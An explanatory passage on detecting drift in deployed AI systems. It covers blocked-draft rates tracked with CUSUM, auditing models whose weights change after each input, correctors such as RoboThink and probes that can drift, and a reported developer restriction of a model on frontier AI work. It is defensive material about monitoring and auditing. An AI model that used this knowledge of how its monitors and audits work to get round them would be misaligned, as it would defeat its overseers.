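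The check's own record solves much of this problem. In the example, the share of drafts it blocks rises from 0.36% to 1.8%, which CUSUM would detect within about 950 drafts, without extra grading. Developers should store the original drafts as well as the delivered replies, and treat a rise in corrections as a sign of drift. Similarly, with a robot, if the agent keeps reporting the same offset, someone should repair the motor.

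Customers don't have these records. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* describes a June 2026 system card in which Anthropic reported using prompt changes, steering and light fine-tuning to make the model less useful for developing frontier AI. These measures affected about 0.03% of traffic, and Anthropic said it would not tell users when they applied. The measures were intentional and unrelated to drift, but a customer who tested the model on such tasks could easily have mistaken them for a decline in the model itself.

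### Auditing a system that keeps changing

The method that adapts at every step changes the model's weights after each input, so an auditor would get only one response from each version. Detecting a rise from 0.4% to 0.9%, as in the earlier example, takes about 4,050 responses from each version. Retraining every few hours at least leaves a fixed model to test between updates.

Many online corrections avoid this problem because they don't change the weights. Auto mode allows or blocks actions, and RoboThink changes only the text that a trained policy reads. An auditor can test the model and the check separately, then use the logs to see how they behaved together. An auditor can also read Drift2Act's fixed table of gains in advance, but the controller can still create new versions of the model by retraining it.

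The corrector can also drift. Across ten agents, RoboThink's success rate had a 0.96 correlation with the accuracy of the agent's estimates, and operators can swap agents without retraining the policy. If the agent runs behind a commercial API, an unannounced update could therefore change how the robot moves. A probe, like a trait direction, may also become less accurate when the model it monitors changes. Developers should give the corrector its own baseline and null test, and repeat its tests after every update to either model.
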